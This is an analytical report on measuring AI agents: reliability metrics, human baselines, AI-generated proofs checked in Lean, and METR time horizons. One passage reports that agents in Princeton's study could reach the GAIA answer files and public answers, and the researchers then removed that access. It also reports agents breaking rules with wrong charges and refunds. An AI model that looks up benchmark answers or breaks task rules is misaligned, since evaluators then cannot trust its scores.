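Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models find difficult, so the low scores don't reflect performance on ordinary programming. The comparison between Opus and Astra is more useful. Their average scores, which include partial credit, are too close to separate statistically, but Opus solved more tasks at least once, while Astra solved more tasks on every attempt. Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Opus to users who can run several attempts and check them, and Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. Opus's results may be slightly inflated, because the team discarded and repeated 27 Opus runs that had reached a limit on steps or output.

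A benchmark score that hardly changes when testers repeat the whole benchmark is not evidence of a reliable agent, because the average can hide variation in the agent's results on each task. Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than those of any other model in the study. Yet its overall score was the most stable of the seven, with a margin of 0.4 points for differences between runs, because good luck on some tasks cancelled out bad luck on others.

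### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which a group at Princeton University first released in February 2026, divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change, and predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that causes. The group measures these dimensions with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1 (best).

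| Dimension | Measure | How the group calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
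| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and other resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Instructions | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
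| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

For outcome consistency, a task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs, 0.36 if it solves it in four, and 0.04 if it solves it in three. Over many runs, the erratic invoice agent would score 0.64 and the predictable one 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, because the measure separates consistency from ability. That agent's pass^k score would be zero. Outcome consistency therefore helps show how an agent fails, but an employer also needs to know how often it succeeds.

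Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong ones.

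The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The group reports safety separately because an average would hide the disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

The final version of the paper reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. One is GAIA, whose 165 tasks require an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. The other is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original set had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

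The group ran each task five times. It then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It used GPT-4o to look for broken rules in the record of the run, so the safety scores depend on how well GPT-4o judged them.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

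The paper's main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA. One possible reason is that the airline agent has a small set of permitted actions, while an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules, but consistency improved little. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents tended to choose similar types of actions from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the group suggests this is because a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs can vary more.

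Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website reports the same measures. In late November 2026, its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that the finding still holds for these models, with a clear jump in accuracy for all four and a far slower rise in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Claude Fable models, so it doesn't show whether the finding holds for the current generation.

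How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one measures it. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the reliability scale leaves less room for improvement, since even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness. Reliability still lags, but by less, if we compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent makes about three-quarters fewer errors than the least accurate, while the most reliable agent's shortfall is a little under 60% smaller than the least reliable agent's.

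Reliability and accuracy are also more closely related than the paper's emphasis on separating them might suggest. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable. The lack of progress from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on GAIA is stronger evidence for the group's view, because that comparison is between each model and its own predecessor.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. They say their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments. They also note that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. If the trend were linear, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt the trend is linear because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

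The blog post gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, but the formula behind those figures wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero. With the corrected formula, the tracker's scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The group also found that its agents could access the GAIA answers in a file that came with each task and on public websites, and it removed that access for the final version. Neither correction reversed the main finding.

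### Reworded instructions and failing tools

Repeating a task under identical conditions is an easier test than real use, where customers phrase the same request in different ways and software sometimes fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, with reworded requests and software failures. As in τ-bench, a program checked the final state of the records, so agents could use any sequence of steps that produced the right result.

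With the original instructions, agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time. Their success rate fell to 88.1% when Gupta paraphrased the instructions, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through, and to 84.0% when tools also failed. A person might also make mistakes when a customer corrects a request halfway through.

Gupta also tested each type of fault separately. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out and in 93.75% when a service refused requests because the agent had made too many. An agent can retry immediately after a timeout, but it has to wait after a refusal, and some agents gave up instead. A simple agent recovered from 81% of the faults it met, compared with 67% for an agent designed to reflect on its mistakes.

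These results are weak evidence about agents in general. The study tested two models, both now old, on 20 tasks, with two runs of each task per condition. The difference between timeouts and refusals is four runs out of 80. Gupta also describes the 96.9% inconsistently, as success in a single run in one place and as success in both runs in another.

The larger Princeton study, however, supports the general pattern. Most of its models handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely. On the tracker, the three most reliable agents keep between 84% and 90% of their normal accuracy when the instructions are reworded. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks, probably because a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

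Changes that should make no difference can still make an agent less reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered only the appearance of the desktop in two of three runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%.

### Retries, checks and human review

An unreliable agent can still be part of a reliable process. If the erratic invoice agent could try again whenever it made a mistake, only one invoice in a thousand would still be wrong after three attempts. Retrying wouldn't help the predictable agent, though, and any retry depends on detecting the mistake.

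Real agents gain less from retries than the calculation for the erratic agent suggests. In the OSWorld study, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If its attempts had been independent, allowing up to five retries after a failure would have raised its success rate to more than 99%. The rate rose only to 64.5%, because the agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. With retries, the share of tasks it solved in all three repetitions of the experiment rose from 45.4% to 55.7%.

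Clearer instructions helped about as much as retries. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what the scoring program would accept, and GPT-5 then solved 57.6% of them in all three runs without retries. Some of the apparent unreliability had come from vague requests that the agent interpreted differently each time. With retries and specific feedback on what had gone wrong, the figure reached 63.2%. An employer could give the same kind of help, but it takes someone's time, and few employers have a scoring program with the right answers built in.

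Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words is cheaper but less dependable. In a test on three smaller models, it made two more consistent and one less consistent. For all three, the number of tasks solved in every run was still lower than the average number solved per run.

Human review works well when errors are quick to spot. If doing a task takes an hour and checking it takes five minutes, an agent that is wrong one time in ten can save a lot of work. The agent saves little if the reviewer has to redo the analysis to find the mistake. Automatic checks have limits too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI code changes that had passed the tests.

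A company could save time by reviewing only the answers the agent is unsure about, but this requires good discrimination. The tracker's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent is one of the two that score 0.54, so its stated confidence identifies its mistakes hardly better than chance. An employer relying on this agent would have to check nearly everything or find another way to choose which answers to review.

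Checks must also happen before an agent can do damage. A draft letter can wait for approval, but an agent that has sent money to the wrong account can't simply try again. The Princeton group therefore sets a higher standard for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person approves. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable acting alone. For some work, such as brainstorming, variation between runs is an advantage.

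Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent acting alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. This range is their judgement, and the right figure surely depends on how much harm an error would do. But tests with five or six runs per task can't establish accuracy close to that level. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time on a given kind of task, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. They would also need almost perfect tasks, because a few faulty answer keys would produce more apparent failures than the agent's real mistakes.

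### The missing human comparison

People are inconsistent too, but none of these studies measured how much. METR times professionals on its tasks but calculates task length from successful attempts only, so its estimates don't show how often the same person would succeed again. The closest evidence so far is indirect. In METR's other study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that their projects had once approved.

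A low pass^k doesn't show that a person would do better. A careful clerk with a 95% chance of getting any invoice right would have a pass^8 of 0.66, meaning a 66% chance of getting eight in a row right, and many employers would be content with that clerk. An agent should have to meet the same standard, at least where its errors have similar consequences. An agent's errors may do more harm, because a company can run thousands of copies of it, and a weakness they all share could affect far more customers than one clerk's bad habit.

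Human consistency is harder to measure than an agent's because people remember a task they have already done, whereas testers can restart an agent with no memory of its first attempt. Instead of repeating one task, testers could give professionals and agents the same set of versions, differing only in details such as names and amounts. They could also ask both to state their confidence after each version, which would show whether people are any better than agents at knowing when they are wrong.

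## Humans and AI on the same problems

The most direct way to test whether an agent outperforms people is to give both the same problems. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on those problems under specified conditions. The group may be hired professionals, champions in an international contest, or a whole profession that has worked on a problem for years without solving it. Each of these groups sets a higher standard than the one before but covers a narrower range of work.

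### What a human baseline has to report

Capable people can do badly on a test because they have too little time, lack the software they normally use, or see no reason to try hard. AI companies work hard to get the best performance out of a model, so a comparison is fair only if the testers make a similar effort to help people perform at their best.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its rules for human baselines draw on work by Wei and colleagues (2025), and nearly all of them would suit a test of accounting or programming equally well. A report should state:

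- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group
- how well they did, with a margin of uncertainty
- how their test differed from the AI's
- how much time they had, and how much they used
- which tools and sources they could use
- how the testers motivated them, for example with bonuses for high scores, and any sign that people weren't trying

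The meaning of a result can depend on which questions each human expert answers. If experts answer only the questions in their own speciality, the AI is compared with a team of specialists. That is a much higher standard than comparing it with a single expert who answers every question, mostly outside their field.

Few benchmarks come close to meeting these rules. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in which a model answers questions about images. About half gave no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score but not how many people produced it. Only one mentioned a time limit.

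The team then measured how much such details matter. It showed people 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, each cut down to two possible answers. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or until the person moved on, and the question came either before or after it. People who glimpsed the image and then saw the question were right 66.9% of the time. Those who read the question first and took as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 scored higher than the first group and only six scored higher than the second.

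Even when people had unlimited time rather than a glimpse, they scored below what people can achieve. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, they scored 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's creators had published a human score of 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer options, but Kang and colleagues suspect that many of the details were too small to see on a screen of fixed size, where participants couldn't zoom in. A model that scored 70% on these questions would have beaten the participants, but perhaps only because they couldn't see the details.

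Average scores also don't show which questions the models and people got right. Each of the 20 models, including the 14 that scored lower overall than people in the best condition, correctly answered at least 32 questions that most of those people got wrong. A model can therefore be worse than people on average and still be better at some of the tasks.

### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, produced one of the few recent baselines with hired professionals (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). It gave four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years of experience on average. The tasks were based on the month-end close, the work of settling a company's accounts for the month. Each required the accountants to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Mercor marked their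 work against a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

The accountants scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It finished each one in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, but had to drop that question because the models left no room for improvement.

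Barton puts the cost at $0.21 for each criterion that Claude met and $10.35 for each one that an accountant met, valuing the accountants' time at the median US wage for the job. Much of this 49-fold difference comes from the accountants' low scores, which raise their cost per criterion met. The difference per attempt would be closer to 18-fold. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the work.

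The 12 accountants' score of 37% was roughly what Mercor had expected, which was about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from one at mid-level. The tasks were simplified versions of ones from Mercor's own benchmark, which it had designed to stump AI models. Mercor had added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and built on one another, so an accountant who overlooked a single number could lose most of the marks. The score therefore does not mean that accountants get most of a company's books wrong.

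Barton also notes that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. This made the tasks harder and left out skills such as talking to clients and asking the right questions. The missing context probably put the accountants at a greater disadvantage than Claude. Someone who closes the same company's books every month learns where the awkward entries are, so the gap in accuracy would probably be smaller in a real job. The gap in speed is harder to attribute to missing context. An agent that needs ten minutes leaves a lot of time for a person to review the result.

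Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read the study. The perfect scores mean that these particular tasks can no longer separate the best models. But Barton argues that useful tests now need tasks that many experts spend tens of hours building, which is an argument for buying what Mercor sells. That interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it would be useful for someone without it to repeat the study.

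The study provides stronger evidence about Claude's performance on these four tasks than about month-end work in general. If attempts are independent, 20 successes out of 20 rule out a true success rate below about 86% with 95% confidence. More successes on the same tasks would raise that figure, but they would not show how Claude handles a fifth company with different books.

### How good is the best person in a sample?

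Barton reports that the best models beat all 12 accountants in the study. How impressive that is depends on how good the best of 12 accountants is likely to be.

If testers draw n people at random from a profession whose members are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the best person drawn has an average rank of n/(n+1). This follows from the chance that all n people rank below some point x, which is xⁿ. The n ranks are also like points scattered at random along a line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into n+1 gaps with the same average length, and the best person is one gap from the top. The best of 12 accountants would be at 12/13 on average, or about the 92nd percentile.

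The best person in any one study may rank well above or below the average rank of the best person across samples of that size. The chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one above the 90th percentile is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 95% with 29 people.

| People in the sample | Average percentile of the best | Chance of including someone above the 90th percentile | Chance of including someone above the 99th |
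|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83rd | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 92nd | 72% | 11% |
| 29 | 97th | 95% | 25% |
| 299 | 99.7th | over 99.9% | 95% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires an AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. To be fairly sure of including such a person in each comparison, testers would have to recruit 29 professionals in each of hundreds of occupations. They could instead estimate the 90th percentile from the spread of everyone's scores, which needs fewer people but relies on an assumption about the top of the range, where they have the least data.

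These numbers also assume random sampling, which hardly ever happens. People who accept paid test work may have fewer clients than their colleagues or be unusually confident. If the best accountants are too busy or too expensive to take part, the top of the sample will be lower than the formula's estimate.

The highest score in a small study usually reflects luck as well as skill, especially when each person does only a few tasks, so it overstates how well that person would do next time. Testers could correct for this by giving the top scorers a second set of tasks and counting only the new results.

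Accountants' average score is easier to estimate than their maximum. Assuming a plausible standard deviation of 25 points among the 12 accountants' scores, the true average for accountants like them is probably between about 21% and 53%. Claude's 100% is far above that range, so the study is good evidence that Claude does these tasks better than a typical licensed accountant with a few years' experience. It is weaker evidence that Claude does them better than the top tenth of the profession, some of whom might also have scored 100%.

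### Contests

Contests attract the best people, so testers don't have to find them. Contestants train for years, care about the result, and all face the same new problems under the same time limit. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is open to people under 20, and most countries choose their teams through several national rounds, so its few hundred contestants are the top of a much larger group.

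Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems each scored 100% at the 2026 IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42. The newspaper Dawn reported that this was enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants win, but that five human contestants scored the full 42.

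The 2026 result puts the two systems level with the top 1% of contestants, a group of seven people. It can't show whether the systems are better than those seven, because 42 is the maximum score. On harder problems, the systems might have scored well above them or might have scored below them.

OpenAI's system beat every human team at the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). It solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Neither IMO result shows an AI system beating every human contestant. The ICPC margin was one problem in a single contest, though, and a different set of 12 problems could have reversed the result.

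Contest rules limit people in ways that have no clear equivalent for a machine. At the ICPC, three students share one computer for five hours. Even with the same five hours, an AI system can work on every problem at once, and its developer decides how much computing power to use. This difference hardly matters for whether a company could get the answers in time, but it matters more for whether the AI would still win at the same cost.

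The IMO's organisers publish results for all the human contestants, including those who solved nothing, but companies can choose whether to announce their AI systems' results. Xiaohongshu stressed that its perfect score came under the IMO's official judging process. Official judging is better evidence than a company's own marking, but it doesn't show how many other systems tried the problems and did worse.

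A medal is weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than of a person's. An employer who sees an IMO gold medal on an application can reasonably assume that the applicant also reads carefully, learns quickly and can follow an argument in a meeting, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They are less closely linked in AI systems, as the gap between mathematics and education on *Agents' Last Exam* showed. Contest problems are also short and precisely stated, and contestants know that a solution exists, which is rarely certain for tasks at work.

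### Problems that a profession had not solved

An open problem in mathematics sets a higher standard than a contest. An AI that solves one has done better on that problem than everyone who had tried it, so there is no need to estimate how good the best person in a sample is.

An open problem sets a higher standard for AI the harder people have tried to solve it. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A few specialists may have worked on other open problems for only a few weeks, and solving one of those might only show that people hadn't yet put in the time.

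The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and is closely linked to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even integer. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had worked out with Anthropic's model Claude.

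The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is much younger. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output stays between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. The minimum influence may shrink as the polynomial's degree rises, but only at a moderate rate. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model running in the company's own scaffold. The proof gives an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

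The result matters for quantum computing because a quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential input, then the next, until the answer is nearly settled. For yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer therefore can't need vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary one on most inputs. According to Aaronson, some specialists and graduate students had built whole research programmes around proving the conjecture. In 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

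### How people checked the proofs

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, far more than a referee could read. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which the author spells out every step as code. A small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The main remaining risks are that the code proves something other than the intended statement, or that a fault in the kernel makes it accept a false proof.

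The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both risks in about a day. They started from the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts had already examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

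*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes logs of the checks as they ran. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Sutherland also published the files so that anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat the checks.

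The Aaronson–Ambainis proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have read and understood it. Four of them, from MIT and Stanford, had written an explanation for other researchers by the time Aaronson announced the result. He had not yet understood the proof himself, and gave the certificate and the experts' understanding as his reasons for believing it.

A computer can check a proof before people understand it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood it or the other proofs released with it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found much of the paper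 unclear and complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance.

Mathematicians want a proof to establish that something is true and to explain why, and this paper did the first very well and the second badly. The software maintainers in METR's study drew a similar distinction when they rejected code that had passed its tests. Here, though, no human had been able to do the part that the AI did well.

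### How much of the work was the AI's

The Riemann proof is evidence of what a mathematician can do with Claude, and only indirectly of what Claude can do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right place to try it. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied ideas he found astonishing.

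On this account, Claude did things near the end that a leading specialist could not have done as quickly. It is unknown whether Claude would have found the same starting point without Alpöge, who had also spent months working with it. The proof shows that mathematicians without AI had been at a disadvantage on this problem, but because of Alpöge's involvement, it can't show whether an agent could replace a mathematician.

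The results OpenAI released in October involved much less guidance. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A person still had to choose the problems and state them clearly, but this is closer to the AI working alone.

### The attempts that failed

A solved problem doesn't show how often the system failed first, or how many other problems it tried without success. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 299 independent attempts, by the same arithmetic that applies to sampling people. Its developer could then publish one proof without reporting the failed attempts.

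The October release is unusual because a rough count of the failures exists. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented an internal model's new results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced claimed results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it tried, or roughly 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all those tried. Another 27% of the 372 solved special cases.

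By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Of the results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By then, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements proved in those certificates matched the original problems, a check that the volunteers later made for the Riemann hypothesis.

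A 6% success rate is extraordinary for open mathematics problems, though it would be terrible for an accountant. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. No mathematician could work through 4,000 open problems from most branches of the subject and solve more than 200 of them. People also fail at most of the open problems they try and rarely publish the failures, so the missing failures don't undermine the claim that the model can do things no human has done. But they do matter to anyone who wants to predict how it will do on the next problem.

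The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was not among the problems that OpenAI reported solving. "Surely they tried it", Aaronson wrote, and he wondered whether it was so much harder than the others. If OpenAI did try it, its model failed on a problem that another company's model solved a few weeks later, and a list of each model's successes would not show that failure.

The famous problems AI has solved may be ones that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because for decades people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. This is a good answer to the charge that someone chose the problem after seeing the result. Forecasters had not thought the problem easy for AI either. Mowshowitz notes that forecasts on the site Metaculus put a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035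 just before the announcement.

But every open problem, even one named long in advance, is on the list because people failed to solve it. If two equally good mathematicians could each solve half of all problems, with no connection between which ones, then on a list of problems the first could not solve, the second would score 50% and the first zero. Humans likewise start with a score of zero on open problems, so the AI can't do worse. A fair comparison of mathematical ability would use new problems that neither side had tried, and would also count those that people solved and the AI did not.

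### From proofs to work that is hard to check

Mathematics suits AI partly because finding a proof is hard but checking one can be easy. When the proof checker Lean rejects a bad proof, the failure wastes only computing time. A developer can therefore get valuable results from a system that fails more than nine times out of ten. Solving an open problem takes only one correct proof in k attempts (a high pass@k), and Lean can identify it.

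Most office work has no such checker. A wrong legal strategy or market forecast can look much like a right one, and the client may not find out for years. An agent that produced one brilliant strategy and nine plausible bad ones would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell them apart. The proofs are therefore very weak evidence of how often an agent's unchecked work is right.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, those methods would apply to much of programming, engineering and experimental science. His claim does not cover the rest of paid work. Some skills behind the proofs, such as keeping a very long argument consistent, should also help with contracts and business plans, but measuring how much they help requires tests on that kind of work, usually with experts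 judging the finished product.

The accountants' tasks lie between the two. They had definite answers, so Mercor could mark them, but they came from ordinary paid work. Claude's 20 perfect attempts are therefore more relevant to employment than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though thousands of accountants could probably have done the tasks with more time and a colleague to check the figures.

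## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

Mercor's accountants took much longer than Claude on the same tasks. METR uses human times like these to measure how hard tasks are instead of to compare speed. It assumes that tasks that take skilled people longer are usually harder, and looks for the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. Time horizons put a two-minute web search and a week of debugging on the same scale. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but testers have to keep finding longer tasks as agents improve.

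### From human times to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians.

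METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and a fourth gives up after 10. METR leaves out the fourth engineer's time. The other three times multiply to 36, and the cube root of 36 is 3.3, so the task counts as 3.3 hours long. An ordinary average of those three times would be 3.7 hours, because the slowest person has more influence on it.

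METR then runs the agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success, P, on a task that takes a person a time t:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P is 0.5 when t equals h. The slope, β, measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

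Under this formula, doubling the task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(β), which is about 2 when β = 0.7. An agent with h = 40 hours and β = 0.7 therefore has even odds on a 40-hour task, 2 to 1 on a 20-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 10-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance of success, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 10 hours. With the same h but β = 0.4, success would fall more gradually with task length, and the 80% horizon would be 3.6 hours.

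To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The range that contains 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

### Results up to May 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

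In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while one early GPT-4 model's horizon fell by more than half. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Horizons measured on different sets of tasks are therefore only roughly comparable.

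The next problem was a shortage of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so far above the estimate because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail, and none longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That model was still the last one on the chart in October.

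### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20 with a new chart, presents METR's latest tests of public models. The new tasks include some that are far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added some open-ended tasks that require judgement, and the models still did worse than people on these.

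The worked example uses a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. The example's slope of 0.7 is only an illustration, so Astra's 80% horizon could be well above or below 10 hours.

The November figures fit the earlier trend. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. The figures also show faster progress than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026. She expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, and gave only about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40.

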